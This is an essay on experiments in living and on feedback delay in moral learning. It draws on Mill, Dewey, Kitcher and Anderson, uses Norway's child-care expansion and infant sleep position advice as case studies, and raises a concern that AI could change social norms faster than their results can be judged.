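# Experiments in living and the time needed to learn from new norms

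## The argument that moral learning has to wait for results

In experiments in living, real people live by a new rule or way of life so that they and others can judge it by its results. The idea comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), who held that only practice can prove the worth of a way of life. The American pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952) later gave a similar but general account of moral inquiry. On both views, moral knowledge depends partly on results, which take time. People can judge a rule for running meetings within days, but judging a rule for bringing up children may take thirty years, because the children have to grow up first.

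This matters mainly when moral rules change fast. The particular worry is that artificial intelligence (AI) could alter work, family life and upbringing so quickly that people adopt new rules before anyone can see their effects.

### One example and four terms

Norway's expansion of child care in the 1970s is an example. In 1968 formal child care covered less than 5 per cent of young children, and policy concentrated on those with special needs. A government white paper of 1972 proposed opening it to everyone, parliament passed a Kindergarten Act in June 1975, and coverage of children aged three to six rose from under 10 per cent that year to over 28 per cent in 1979. *No Child Left Behind* (Havnes and Mogstad, 2009) followed the children into their early thirties and found that the new places had improved their education and their attachment to work. No earlier study had followed the children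 of a universal system that far.

A norm is a shared rule about how people should act, which they uphold by approval and disapproval and sometimes by law. In the Norwegian case, the norm is roughly that a nursery is a proper place for any small child to spend the day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses the word only for informal rules, but the wider sense suits child care better because law, money and opinion are hard to separate there. In either sense, a norm is more than a common habit. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but not because others expect it of them. According to one account in the encyclopedia's entry, the distinctive feature of norms is accountability, meaning that people may praise or blame one another for how they act.

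Norwegian families were engaged in an experiment in living after 1975, whether or not they thought of it that way. Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats such experiments as tests of a conception of the good, with the experience of the people living by it as the evidence. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, remarks on how first-personal this is, since Anderson's model case is Mill's own life. Child care does not fit this model well, because parents make the choice for their children. A child who went to nursery cannot know what growing up at home would have been like, so an outside observer has to compare groups of children.

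The argument about waiting concerns experiments in living, which Popper and Hänni (2023), in *Moral Experiments*, consider largely empirical and usually wider in scale than what they call moral experiments. As an example of a moral experiment, they imagine telling a friend the truth about an unfortunate new dress, where one would normally lie, to find out whether the honesty feels wrong. The main feedback is a moral intuition, which in a case like this can come almost at once.

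Moral learning means revising norms or values for good reasons. A norm that changes through fashion or a shortage of labour may change for better or worse, but this is not yet learning. Railton (2017) writes in *Moral Learning* that "learning is a success term". Without trying to settle which moral theory is correct, he lists features that moral inquiry has under most theories: it is impartial, general and consistent, it does not rest on anyone's special authority, it guides thought and action, and it attends to the harm or benefit of everyone affected. The last feature ties moral learning to outcomes. For example, it would count as learning if Norwegians came to think better of nurseries because they had seen how the children fared, but not if they did so because nurseries had become common.

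Feedback delay is the time from the adoption of a norm until people can observe its main consequences and attribute them to it. For the Norwegian reform, this was about 34 years, from the 1975 Act to the 2009 paper.

### Where the time goes

The delay has four parts, and they do not all respond to the same remedies.

Enough people have to adopt a norm before its results can be observed. In Norway, public money nearly tripled coverage in four years. Without such a push, adoption can start slowly because people are waiting for evidence. Fogli and Veldkamp (2011), in *Nature or Nurture?*, model the entry of American women into paid work on the assumption that women learn how a mother's job affects her children by observing other women nearby. Where few women work, there is little to observe, so other women hold back and the evidence stays thin.

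Those who adopt the norm then have to live under it long enough to feel its effects. That takes a few years at most for a nursery place, but a good part of the marriage for a norm about marriage.

The outcomes then have to appear, which took most of the 34 years in the Norwegian case. The reform fully affected children born between 1973 and 1976, and nobody could observe in 1980 whether they would finish school, find work or depend on welfare. Researchers can look earlier, at a proxy outcome, which is an early measurement used to predict a later result. Havnes and Mogstad review such measurements for large child-care programmes, and the findings conflict. One American study linked pre-school education to better reading and mathematics at school entry, another suggested that for most children the gain had disappeared by the end of the first grade, and a study of subsidised care in Quebec found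 no effect on cognitive skills and substantial harm to non-cognitive development. The Quebec researchers noted that the harm might be a temporary effect of first contact with other children. An early result can therefore be accurate and still mislead researchers about the later one.

The last part is the time people need to agree on what the outcomes show. Children in areas that built many nurseries might have done well anyway. Other changes made at about the same time might also have helped them, a problem called confounding. Havnes and Mogstad compared municipalities where child care expanded a lot with those where it hardly grew, before and after the reform. They also checked that they found no effect when they pretended the reform had happened in earlier years, and they compared siblings with different exposure to the reform. The new nursery places mostly replaced informal care, such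 as relatives and unlicensed minders, and the number of mothers who worked hardly changed. So the study provides a good deal of evidence on how nurseries compare with informal care, but much less on how they compare with care by parents, which many people arguing about the norm would want to know.

Agreement can take decades even when the outcome comes quickly. From the mid-1950s many books on infant care advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care* and the front in 1956; by 1958 his reasons were that a baby on its back might choke on vomit and might flatten its head. Sudden infant death syndrome, the unexplained death of a baby, occurs within months of birth. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed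 83 books and pamphlets and 40 studies to find out when the danger could have been known. By 1970 two studies had compared babies who died with babies who did not. In their combined results, the odds of death were about three times as high for front sleepers as for back sleepers (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). The size of the added risk was very uncertain, but it was already unlikely that there was none. Books went on recommending the front until 1988. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

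Two studies are not many, and the comparison of front sleeping with all other positions together reached statistical significance only in 1986, so it is better to treat 1970 as the earliest date when a careful reader could have known of the danger, not the date when everyone should have. Warnings had appeared long before 1970. The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026), a charity's summary of the research, begins with a 1944 study in which 68 per cent of the babies who died had been on their fronts. A short health campaign followed. In 1945 a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with blankets, measured the air they breathed, and rejected suffocation as the explanation. Woolley also objected that the suffocation explanation made parents feel guilty.

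The norm also made front sleeping look less harmful than it was. Low-risk families were the most likely to follow health advice, so while the advice was to use the front position, many of the babies sleeping that way were at lower risk to begin with. This is a form of self-selection, the bias that arises when those who try a practice are already suited or committed to it. The pooled odds ratio for front against back sleeping was 2.95 in studies done before the advice changed and 6.91 in studies done afterwards, when the low-risk families had moved to other positions.

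The two cases took about equally long, 34 years for the Norwegian nurseries and 32 from Spock's change of advice to the last book that recommended putting infants to sleep on their fronts. In Norway, most of that time was spent waiting for children to grow up, which more research money could not have sped up. With infant sleep, the time went into collecting the evidence, reviewing it as a whole and giving up a theory, all of which people could have done sooner.

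### Quick and slow feedback

Many norms raise none of these difficulties. If a shop asks customers to form one line instead of several, everyone can tell by the end of the afternoon whether the wait feels fairer. If a team agrees that nobody interrupts in meetings, its members can tell after a few meetings whether the quieter ones speak more. In both cases, the people who follow the rule are the ones it affects, the effects come soon, and the rule is easy to reverse.

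Norms about marriage, child-rearing and inheritance lack most of these advantages. A couple may need ten or twenty years to find out what a new understanding of marriage has done for them, and their children may need longer. A rule that estates should be divided equally among the children instead of going to the eldest doesn't affect an estate until its owner dies, and its effect on who holds land or wealth builds up over several such deaths. By then some of the people who chose the rule have died. The delay also makes it harder to connect the results to the norm. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms makes the related point that in small, close-knit groups, delayed rewards and punishments often fail because people find them difficult to understand.

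Many norms have both kinds of feedback. Parents who send a child to nursery know within weeks whether the child cries at the door and whether they can now hold a job. They are right to count these consequences. Such early results are also the most likely to determine whether the norm spreads, because they appear while people are still deciding whether to adopt it.

How fast a norm spreads does not determine how fast feedback on it arrives. The same entry notes that smoking in public without asking became unacceptable within a short time, and that new norms often emerge quickly among strangers. A norm about upbringing could spread just as quickly, but learning from its results would still have to wait until the children grew up.

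### The four premises

With these terms in place the argument is short:

1. People can judge some norms well only by how living under them turns out.
2. For many of these norms the outcome takes decades.
3. If people replace such a norm, or make it irreversible, sooner than that, they have adopted it untested.
4. AI could bring about change at that speed.

It follows that AI could have people take up norms in important parts of life without ever learning whether those norms are good ones.

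The first premise is a claim about moral knowledge, and its best-known defence is Dewey's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, he treats a value judgement as a kind of prediction that if people act in a certain way, certain consequences will follow and they will value them. Argument can make the prediction plausible, but people test it by acting on it. The premise covers only "some norms", so argument alone may be able to settle others. Both philosophical argument and the history of what changed people's minds bear on the premise. Anderson (2015) holds that in the American campaign against slavery, moral arguments such as the Golden Rule did little against entrenched racial bias, and that reliable progress needs experiments in living. Other cases to compare are Britain's emancipation of slaves in its colonies and communities that have set out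 to live by new rules of property, work or family.

The second premise is about how long outcomes take, so the evidence for it comes mainly from reforms that researchers have followed for decades. Edmund Burke gave an early version of it in 1790, when he warned, writing against the French Revolution, that "the real effects of moral causes are not always immediate". In the same passage, which Libertarianism.org reproduces in *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*, he adds that a measure which does harm at first may do good in the long run. Work on proxy outcomes and on simulation may count against the premise, because if early measurements or simulated societies could predict the late results well enough, people would not have to wait for them.

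The third premise covers two failures. When people replace a norm early, its results arrive after they have stopped following it and too late to inform their choice of a successor. If results took 34 years and people adopted a new norm of child care every ten, they would adopt three successors before the first results arrived, and each would make the effects of the others harder to identify. When people make a norm irreversible, they may still be following it when the results arrive, but they cannot act on them. The extreme case is lock-in, a state in which a belief, value or norm has become so entrenched that contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. Mathematical models of learning with late feedback can show how much worse a learner does because of a delay and under what conditions the learner settles on the wrong option.

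The argument does not include a recommendation for how to respond. Popper and Hänni also think that people learn about morality by acting, and they conclude that society should encourage moral risk-taking in new fields, including AI, because it yields information.

The fourth premise is a forecast, and the evidence for it differs in kind from the evidence for the others. Some of it is predictions, such as a century of progress within a decade, and some is observations of what people already do with AI at work, at home and with their children. The observations are needed because the premise is about norms, and a technology can advance very fast while the rules people live by stay much the same.

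## Mill's case for trying out ways of life

Mill's case for experiments in living is spread over four works, written over about twenty years, on individual freedom, the position of women, property and socialism. The general principle is in the work on freedom, and most of what he said about the time such experiments need is in the one on socialism.

### Why practice, and why variety

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill applies his argument for freedom of opinion to ways of living. He argues that people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, so they do better to let opposed opinions compete than to enforce one. For the same reason, he thinks there should be "different experiments of living" while people remain imperfect. Anyone should be free to try a way of life, so that its worth can be "proved practically".

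Mill treats other people's traditions and customs as presumptive evidence of what their experience has taught them, and he thinks the young should learn the results of that experience. But the experience may have been too narrow, or people may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, the lesson may not suit someone whose character or circumstances are unusual. And a person who follows a good custom only because it is the custom gets no practice in judging, an ability that Mill thinks grows only with use, like a muscle.

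Mill's point about practice in judging would hold even if nobody learned from anyone else's experiments. He even says that a sensible person's own way of arranging his life is the best because it is his own. This argument for liberty is not about learning, so no delay in the results can weaken it.

Mill argues that uncustomary things need the freest possible scope so that it may "in time appear" which of them deserve to become customs. He does not say here how much time this takes. He says that only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others adopted them, so a society needs many trials and should expect most to fail. He also doubts that one way of life could suit everyone, since people cannot even wear the same boots. A successful trial may therefore show only that a way of life suits people of a certain kind.

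Mill follows the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt in naming two conditions for human development, freedom and "variety of situations". Learning needs both. People who are free to live differently but all live alike have nothing to compare. Variety also saves time. If ten communities each live by a different rule for thirty years, people can then compare ten results, whereas a society that tried the same rules one after another would need three hundred years.

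Mill feared that England was losing its variety. People of different ranks, trades and neighbourhoods had once lived in different worlds, but now they read the same things, went to the same places and had the same hopes. He put this down to schooling, easier travel, commerce and above all the power of public opinion. He still expected change, but wrote that the new despotism of custom allows it only "provided all change together", as when everyone's clothes alter with the fashion once or twice a year.

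This passage comes closest to the worry about fast-changing norms, which is only partly about speed. When everyone adopts a new norm at the same time, nobody is left living by the old one for comparison. If every municipality in Norway had built nurseries at the same rate, researchers would have learned much less from the 34-year wait.

Mill wanted people to be free from social pressure as well as legal interference. Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, rejects the reading on which Mill's limits on interference apply only to the law, and points out that Mill gives at least as much of his argument to informal pressure as to legal penalties. Such pressure can also spoil an experiment, as it did in Mill's own life. He fell in love with Harriet Taylor, who was married, and he and the couple came to an arrangement that let him visit her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia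 of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, the relationship was by all accounts platonic, yet the perceived scandal caused a rift between Mill and many of his friends. Anyone who judged the arrangement by its effects on Mill would have been measuring his friends' disapproval along with the arrangement itself. This is another case of confounding, which toleration can help reduce.

Mill defends experiments that people make at their own risk, in things that "do not primarily concern others". Experiments in upbringing do not meet that condition, because the parents choose and the children bear much of the risk. *On Liberty* therefore clearly supports an adult who wants to live oddly, but gives much weaker support to new norms of child-rearing, which are among the slowest to learn from.

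### A system that nobody had compared with another

A defender of custom can reply that long use is itself a trial. Mill considers this reply in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), where the custom is the legal subordination of women to men. If people had tried the rule of women over men, equality, and various mixed arrangements, and had then settled on the rule of men because experience showed that it made both sexes happiest, its general adoption would be some evidence that it was the best arrangement at the time. Even then, the reasons for it might since have lapsed. But Mill says that people never made such a comparison, and that the arrangement began with men's greater physical strength, an advantage the law later turned into a right.

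He concludes that experience cannot have decided between two courses when people have tried only one. Centuries of use show that humanity could survive and reach its present prosperity under the system, but not whether it would have got there sooner, or got further, under equality. On Mill's reasoning, a norm may be thousands of years old and still untested, because nobody compared it with anything. The argument about waiting can easily obscure this by suggesting that old norms have passed a test that new ones have skipped.

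Mill overstates slightly when he says that no other system ever had a trial, since he himself cites Spartan women, who were in practice freer than other Greek women and showed what training could do. He also offers as some historical evidence for equality that every step in general improvement has gone with a rise in the position of women. He calls this a presumption, but it is a weak one, because improvement may have raised women's position rather than the reverse, or something else may have caused both.

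The old system also distorted the evidence about itself. Mill compares women to a tree grown half in a vapour bath and half in the snow, whose owners believe it took this shape naturally. Women could correct this belief, but their testimony was scarce and mostly what he called "suborned", because women who wrote depended on men for their success and had grown up with the duty of pleasing them. He thought men's knowledge of women would stay superficial until women "have told all that they have to tell", which he expected to happen only gradually.

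Mill called the subordination of women "wrong in itself" and had thought so for as long as he had held political opinions. He put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. He also argued that no one needs to know the nature of women before removing the legal barriers against them, because women will then find out by trying what they can do and want to do.

Mill argued elsewhere that communism needs a trial, so a critic could fairly ask why equality does not. His best answer would be that removing a legal bar leaves each woman free to go on living as before, while abolishing private property leaves nobody that choice. He could add that experience in another field already supported free choice. The conviction that people should choose their own occupations was, he wrote, "the fruit of a thousand years of experience", and societies adopted it only after almost every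 form of the opposite policy had turned out badly. Either way, for Mill, the premise that people can judge some norms only by their results does not apply to the freedom to try them.

### Trials on a moderate scale

Property was a harder case, because the reformers of Mill's day wanted to change the rules for everyone. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (first published in 1848), Mill holds that a society can choose its rules for distributing wealth but not their consequences, which it has to discover by observation and reasoning, as it would any physical truth. He thought people still knew too little about what either private property or socialism could achieve at its best to say which would prevail. He also thought private property had never had a fair trial, because in Europe it had begun with conquest, and the law had since given some people advantages and put obstacles in the way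 of others. He therefore thought that communism at its best should be compared with private property as reform might make it.

Mill thought the socialist schemes could justly claim "opportunity of trial". He had in mind plans for villages of a few thousand people, such as those of Robert Owen and the French theorist Charles Fourier, which people could try "on a moderate scale" and at no risk to anyone else. Liberty Matters' *Mill and Experimentation* finds three conditions in his discussion: people must join without coercion, the scale must be moderate, and a successful scheme must spread by example. These conditions protect outsiders and also help with learning, since a small trial leaves the rest of society as a comparison.

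Mill mentions two past trials, both hard to interpret. In France, associations of workmen had set up their own businesses. Most began by sharing the pay equally, but almost all soon switched to paying by the piece. Mill still thought equal pay met a higher standard of justice and would suit people with a better moral education than his contemporaries had. The early result therefore depended on both the rule and the people then living by it, and a later generation might get a different one.

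His other example is the Jesuit missions in Paraguay, where the priests governed an indigenous population that worked for the community. Mill calls this a successful but short experiment, which diplomacy and foreign force ended too early. The missions lasted from 1609 until Spain expelled the Jesuits in 1767, so he apparently considered a century and a half short for a social system. They are also poor evidence by his own standards. He describes the priests' authority as absolute and thinks the scheme would probably have failed anywhere the gap in knowledge between rulers and ruled was smaller. He also had no testimony from the people who lived under it, whom he dismisses as savages.

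In *Chapters on Socialism*, published in 1879 after his death, Mill contrasts the village schemes with revolutionaries' plans for the state to take over all of a country's land and capital at once. A village scheme can prove itself before it spreads. The revolutionaries would stake everyone's livelihood on their private opinion, "unconfirmed as yet by any experimental verification", and Mill thought that anyone willing to do this must be very sure of their own wisdom and very careless of other people's suffering. He saw that their plan was popular because it promised quick results, so its supporters could hope to see all their wishes come true in their own lifetimes. Reformers who start with village schemes may not live to learn whether their ideas work.

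### How long a trial has to last

The verdict takes so long because people must be educated for communism. Communism, as Mill describes it, needs people who will work hard for the common interest without extra pay. Such people existed, and he believed that education could in principle produce many more. But this improvement is slow because "the future generation is educated by the present", and teachers can make their pupils only so much better than they are themselves. Mill also accepted the socialists' argument that existing society trained people badly for communism and that only a communist community could train them well. He replied that such a community must then prove by experiment that it can do so.

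A trial therefore has to establish both whether any group of people is already good enough to make the system work and whether they can give their children the education needed to keep it going permanently. A group of adults might answer the first question within a few years, but the second takes much longer. If a community starts with members aged about thirty and their children are born in its first ten years, the last of those children reach twenty in its thirtieth year. It may not be clear before the sixtieth year whether they can in turn bring up children who sustain the community.

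A trial that ends with its founders therefore shows little about whether the system would work as a permanent way of life, however happy the founders were. Mill also argues that many difficulties of communism, such as quarrels over who should do which work, would be little felt "for some time at least" in a community of select people who were eager for the experiment to succeed. A plan for a whole society has to work with average people and with those well below average. Mill is warning about what is now called self-selection, and he also implies that the members' eagerness may wear off.

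The two points are connected, although Mill does not say so. The founders' children did not choose to join, so they are the first members who are not there out of enthusiasm. The second generation therefore tests whether the system works for more ordinary people, as well as whether its schools work. The test is imperfect because these children had unusually committed parents, and because those who like the life least may leave, so that only volunteers remain again.

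Mill's own rules also lead to self-selection, because he wants only willing people to take part. Their success is the weakest evidence of how everyone else would fare. Failure can be stronger evidence, since a scheme that breaks down among hand-picked enthusiasts on good land is unlikely to do better with a random sample of the population. Even then, an observer has to rule out outside causes, such as the foreign force that ended the missions in Paraguay.

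### Two modern readings

Later philosophers disagree about what an experiment in living tests and what people should wait for. In her 1991 article, Anderson takes Mill's own life as the model and treats it as a test of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's view of the good. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* describes Bentham as holding that pleasures do not differ in quality and that it does not matter morally which objects people take pleasure in. Mill's father, an ally of Bentham, brought him up to lead the next generation of reformers. Mill started Greek at three and Latin at eight, studied under his father's daily supervision, and had absorbed Bentham's philosophy before adulthood.

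At twenty Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about at once. He answered no and felt he had nothing left to live for. He began to recover through the poetry of Wordsworth and other Romantics, and from then on he held that people need to cultivate their feelings as well as reform their institutions. Schliesser quotes the test that Anderson draws from this episode, which is that a conception of the good must offer people a way of understanding themselves that they find compelling and that can explain both the crisis and the recovery. Bentham's theory did not do this for Mill and offered no remedy.

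A single life is weak evidence against Bentham. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also attributes Mill's crisis to the intensity of his studies and the weight of expectation on him, and an overworked young man might have broken down under any philosophy. It adds that such episodes recurred throughout his life, which casts some doubt on the idea that his new view had solved the problem. The crisis began with a thought experiment, in which Mill learned that the reforms would not satisfy him by imagining that they had already happened. But he had lived by Bentham's creed for years by then, and a newcomer to it might have given a different answer.

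In this case the feedback delay was about seventeen years, from Mill's first Greek lessons in about 1809 to his crisis of 1826. The delay was longer for everyone else, because although Mill published his criticism of Bentham in an 1838 essay, his full account of the experience behind it appeared only in the *Autobiography* of 1873, about 64 years after the experiment began.

Ryan Muldoon's *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living* (2015) uses the idea differently, to argue against theories of public reason, which justify political rules by reasons that all citizens could share. Muldoon would instead justify a political culture by its members' ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives. In the passages that Schliesser quotes, experiments are collective, and the larger ones explore conceptions of the right (what people owe one another) as well as of the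 good (what makes a life go well). Trying out a rule about how believers and unbelievers should share a school takes many people, whereas one person can try out a life devoted to poetry.

Muldoon also describes the process as a "permanent competition of perspectives" with no final verdict. Muldoon's *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* develops this idea into a procedure for repeatedly revising the terms of a social contract. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to the book, successful small-scale innovations will spread beyond the communities that tried them.

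Anderson's kind of test ends, at least for the person concerned. It takes as long as someone needs to live by a view, run into trouble with it and make sense of the trouble, which may be most of a youth or a marriage. Muldoon's kind has no set end. People can act on what they have learned so far and revise it later, so a long delay does less harm, provided that rival ways of life are still practised when the results appear. If everyone in a society changes at once, Muldoon's test fails however long the society waits, but someone there could still discover, as Mill did, that the shared view of the good did not work for him. A weakness of Muldoon's account is that people may choose a practice over its rivals because of its early effects alone.

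### Who judges the result, and by what standard

Scientists can usually agree on how to read a thermometer, but, as Swan notes, two people who disagree about whether a way of life is worthwhile will very likely also disagree about which of them has the sense and experience to tell.

Mill also judges ways of life by more than one standard. In *Chapters on Socialism* he expects communist associations to multiply if they prove "durable and prosperous". In the *Principles* he guesses that the choice between socialism and private property will depend mainly on which allows more liberty and spontaneity. In *The Subjection of Women* he appeals to the advantage of humanity in general. These standards can conflict, since a community might be rich, long-lived and stifling, which is roughly what he feared communism would be. They also take different lengths of time to apply. It takes generations to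 learn whether a village lasts, but perhaps only a few harvests to learn whether it can feed itself.

A deeper difficulty is that the experiment may change the people who judge it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also alter what they care about. Having a child is a central example. People cannot know beforehand what it will be like for them, and afterwards they assess it with preferences that the experience helped to form. Paul asks how one person can choose rationally in such a case, but the difficulty also affects anyone who hopes to learn from other people's experiments. If members of a commune come to love communal life, they may have discovered its value, or the commune may have trained them to like it. Mill said much the same about women whose upbringing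 had taught them to value submission. If he discounts the contentment of wives for this reason, he cannot accept that of commune members at face value.

Mill could reply that training people to approve of their way of life often fails. His own upbringing was designed to make him a convinced follower of Bentham, yet as a young man he turned against Bentham's account of happiness. When people reject a way of life that taught them to approve of it, their rejection is stronger evidence than their approval would have been. But this only helps identify bad results. When people are content, it can't show whether their contentment is well founded or the result of indoctrination.

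Good experiments in living are easier to recognize when their members are free to leave. Mill remarks in the *Principles* that being able to quit a position often makes the whole difference between finding it painful and finding it pleasant. Approval from people who could leave, and who know something of life elsewhere, is better evidence than approval from people who have no alternative. Mill also writes in *The Subjection of Women* that people are rarely completely sincere with someone they have to look up to. An observer should therefore ask whether members can complain safely before counting their complaints.

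Mill's best-known reply comes from *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he says that the more valuable of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all of the people who have experienced both. He proposed this test for pleasures. Extending it to whole ways of life has some appeal, because it excludes critics who have never tried the new way and members who have known nothing else. But people who have lived in both ways are often converts or leavers, with reasons of their own for preferring one, and the way they lived first may have shaped their response to the second. No one can judge norms of upbringing by this test, because each person has only one childhood.

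Competent judges, where they exist, are available only for a limited time. After the norms of marriage change, only people who were adults before the change can compare the old kind of marriage with the new from experience, and nearly all of them will have died within about seventy years. If the new norm's main effects take longer than that to appear, almost no one who remembers the old norm will be alive to judge them, and the comparison will have to rest on written records or on communities that never made the change.

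## Pragmatist accounts of moral inquiry

Mill wanted people to try out ways of life, but he judged the results by several standards that can conflict. John Dewey thought that people could test their standards too, by acting on them and living with the results. Philip Kitcher and Elizabeth Anderson later built on Dewey's work. Kitcher describes ethics as a very old practice for dealing with the problems of living together, and Anderson asks who gets to design an experiment and interpret its results.

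### From a failed habit to a tested judgment

Dewey begins with habit. According to Anderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him, the most important habits are customs, which a group shares and passes on to its children. A custom starts as a way to meet a need, and people may keep it up long after they have forgotten why it began. They follow it without thinking, which saves effort while conditions stay the same. When conditions change, the old behaviour may have unintended results, and people then have to think about what they are doing.

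Suppose a firm's staff have always answered colleagues' messages immediately. This norm worked well when messages came by office telephone. Now they come to the staff's personal phones until midnight, and people sleep badly and lose their tempers. The habit has failed, but so far the staff only vaguely sense that something is wrong.

Next they have to define the problem. They might blame the number of messages, the hour they arrive, or a few inconsiderate colleagues, and each would need a different remedy. They decide that the hour is to blame.

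Someone then proposes that nobody should send messages after six. Dewey treats this value judgment as a prediction about what people will value. It fails if the staff go on sleeping badly, or if they sleep well but find that they miss the contact. Before they act, the staff try out the proposal in imagination. Dewey thinks they will do this better if they have described the problem clearly, considered several solutions and estimated the consequences as fully as they can.

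They then follow the new rule for three months. They do sleep better, but the rule also has a consequence that nobody foresaw. Some parents used to leave at three to collect their children, then finish their work in the evening with colleagues' help. They can no longer do this, and a few have cut their hours.

The staff could now keep the rule or drop it. They could also reconsider what the problem was, as a doctor may reconsider a diagnosis when the treatment fails. Perhaps people minded feeling obliged to answer evening messages, rather than receiving them. So they agree that anyone may write at any hour and nobody has to reply before morning. This rule is also a hypothesis, and they will have to live with it for a while to find out whether it is any better.

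The staff learned from the trial that evening work mattered to some of them, which they had not set out to discover. Dewey considers such discoveries one of the purposes of acting on a value judgment. He also holds that even the best-confirmed judgment remains provisional, because circumstances change and people never see the results of trials they did not run.

A norm of upbringing would go through the same steps far more slowly, and Dewey's method does not speed them up. But during Dewey's lifetime the United States went from a mostly rural, farming society to an urban, industrial one, and he thought that traditional morality suited conditions that no longer existed. If he was right, people who keep an old norm while they wait for evidence about a new one are not necessarily safer, because nobody has tested the old norm in the new conditions either. The evidence may also be out of date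 when it comes, since a study that takes 34 years describes what a norm did for children who grew up decades ago.

### Policies as working hypotheses

Dewey (1927), in *The Public and Its Problems*, applied the same method to politics. In the last chapter, *The Problem of Method*, he asks people to treat policies as "working hypotheses, not as programs to be rigidly adhered to and executed". They should observe the consequences constantly, with proper equipment, and be ready to revise the policy. He does not mean that governments should run laboratory experiments. He is criticizing people who believe in "individualism" or "collectivism" as such, and so think they know what to do without finding out what a policy does. Dewey expected people to go on disagreeing about which policy to try, but he hoped fewer of them would hold opinions without evidence.

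Dewey complained that the public spent large sums on school buildings but had only just begun to fund research into what affects children's mental and moral development. Without such research, people could follow a policy on upbringing for a whole generation and learn very little from it.

Dewey's two demands can also conflict when a norm's effects are slow to appear. If a government keeps changing its child-care rules in response to what it observes, nobody learns the long-run effect of any of them. If it keeps the rules fixed for thirty years, it learns more about their effects but may have to ignore early signs of harm. Letting different towns keep different rules would ease the conflict, for the reason Mill gave in calling for variety.

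Dewey's views on education suggest another way to deal with late results. He wanted schools and parents to develop children's abilities and let the resulting habits meet the needs of the future, rather than shape children to fit a predetermined picture of the adult or society. Adults find their habits hard to change because they are attached to them, but children can still learn to question, experiment and sympathise. A generation brought up this way might be readier to act on late results. However, finding out whether such schooling produces flexible adults also takes decades.

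Dewey also thought the people affected should take part in the observing. He wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. He wanted experts to establish facts and make them public, but not to decide policy on their own, because experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve.

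### Ethics as a way of solving problems

Kitcher set out his account in *The Ethical Project* (2011) and developed it in *Moral Progress* (2021). It starts with a history of ethics, which *Beyond the Hall of Mirrors* (Thomas, 2014) summarises from a book of Kitcher's essays. In this history, our ancestors lived in bands of about 30 to 150, much as chimpanzees and bonobos do. Living this way requires some altruism, which Kitcher understands as bringing one's own wishes closer to what others seem to want, without expecting a return. Our ancestors' altruism was limited, and its failures put the band's social life at risk. Ethics began when people became able to make and follow rules, so that someone tempted to keep all the food would share it anyway.

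Kitcher thinks this happened at least 50,000 years ago. He estimates that for about 80 per cent of the time since then, people worked out their rules by discussion in small groups whose members knew one another well. He bases this on archaeology, research into apes and present-day hunter-gatherers such as the !Kung, and offers it only as a way that ethics could have developed. If it is roughly right, people in these groups could learn of a rule's immediate effects quickly, because anyone with a grievance could raise it with the whole band, but they still had to wait as long as anyone else to see how children raised under the rule turned out.

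Kitcher compares moral progress to progress in technology. In his account, people make moral progress when they solve a problem they could not solve before, or solve one more fully or efficiently. Nobody needs a theory of progress to see that one tool does a job better than another. Kitcher explains moral truth in terms of progress, so the true principles are the ones that would stay in place as people went on making progress. Solutions also create new problems. Once rules had made life in the group more stable, people could begin to ask what makes a life go well, and the answers sometimes conflicted with those rules.

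Thomas objects that Kitcher describes the early groups as more equal than they were. Some Native American societies were roughly egalitarian when Europeans first encountered them, but many others had firm ranks and excluded whole classes of adults from making the rules. Thomas thinks Kitcher's basic hypothesis survives this objection, because unequal rules can also prevent conflict. But this defence creates a difficulty for Kitcher's account of progress, because if a caste system can solve the original problem of ethics, solving that problem is not enough to make a system good.

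Part of Kitcher's answer is to make moral inquiry more systematic than it has been. His model is an ideal conversation, which *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) describes in detail. Everyone the matter may affect takes part, knows the relevant facts, and treats the others with sympathy and as equals. Someone who wants relief from a situation raises it, and the others decide whether it is urgent. If it is, they suggest responses, assess them and try them out until they find one that everyone affected would endorse. Kitcher knows that people cannot hold such a conversation about every moral problem. When they deliberate alone, he says, they should try to follow the course the conversation would have taken.

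Kitcher counts a change as progress only if people would keep it through an endless series of further justified decisions. Nobody can observe an endless series, so nobody can finally confirm that a new norm is progress. People can still be justified in adopting a norm today, and their confidence can grow each time it survives a serious review. A norm's age is not evidence in its favor if it has lasted only because nobody reviews it. Mill made a similar point about the subordination of women. If people drop a norm after ten years because fashions have changed, that is not evidence against it either.

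Thomas mainly criticizes Kitcher for relying too much on what goes on in people's heads. Kitcher describes moral experiments as changes to the social world that people judge "by trying to live with them", but Thomas points out that he does so in very few places in the essays. Most of the discussion is about imagining outcomes and about an "impartial spectator", an imagined observer who sees one's conduct without bias. Thomas thinks Dewey would have put more weight on habits, which depend on people's surroundings as well as their attitudes. In the example of the firm, a manager could sincerely agree that nobody needs to answer at night, but the staff would still answer if their phones kept ringing and promotions went to those who replied first.

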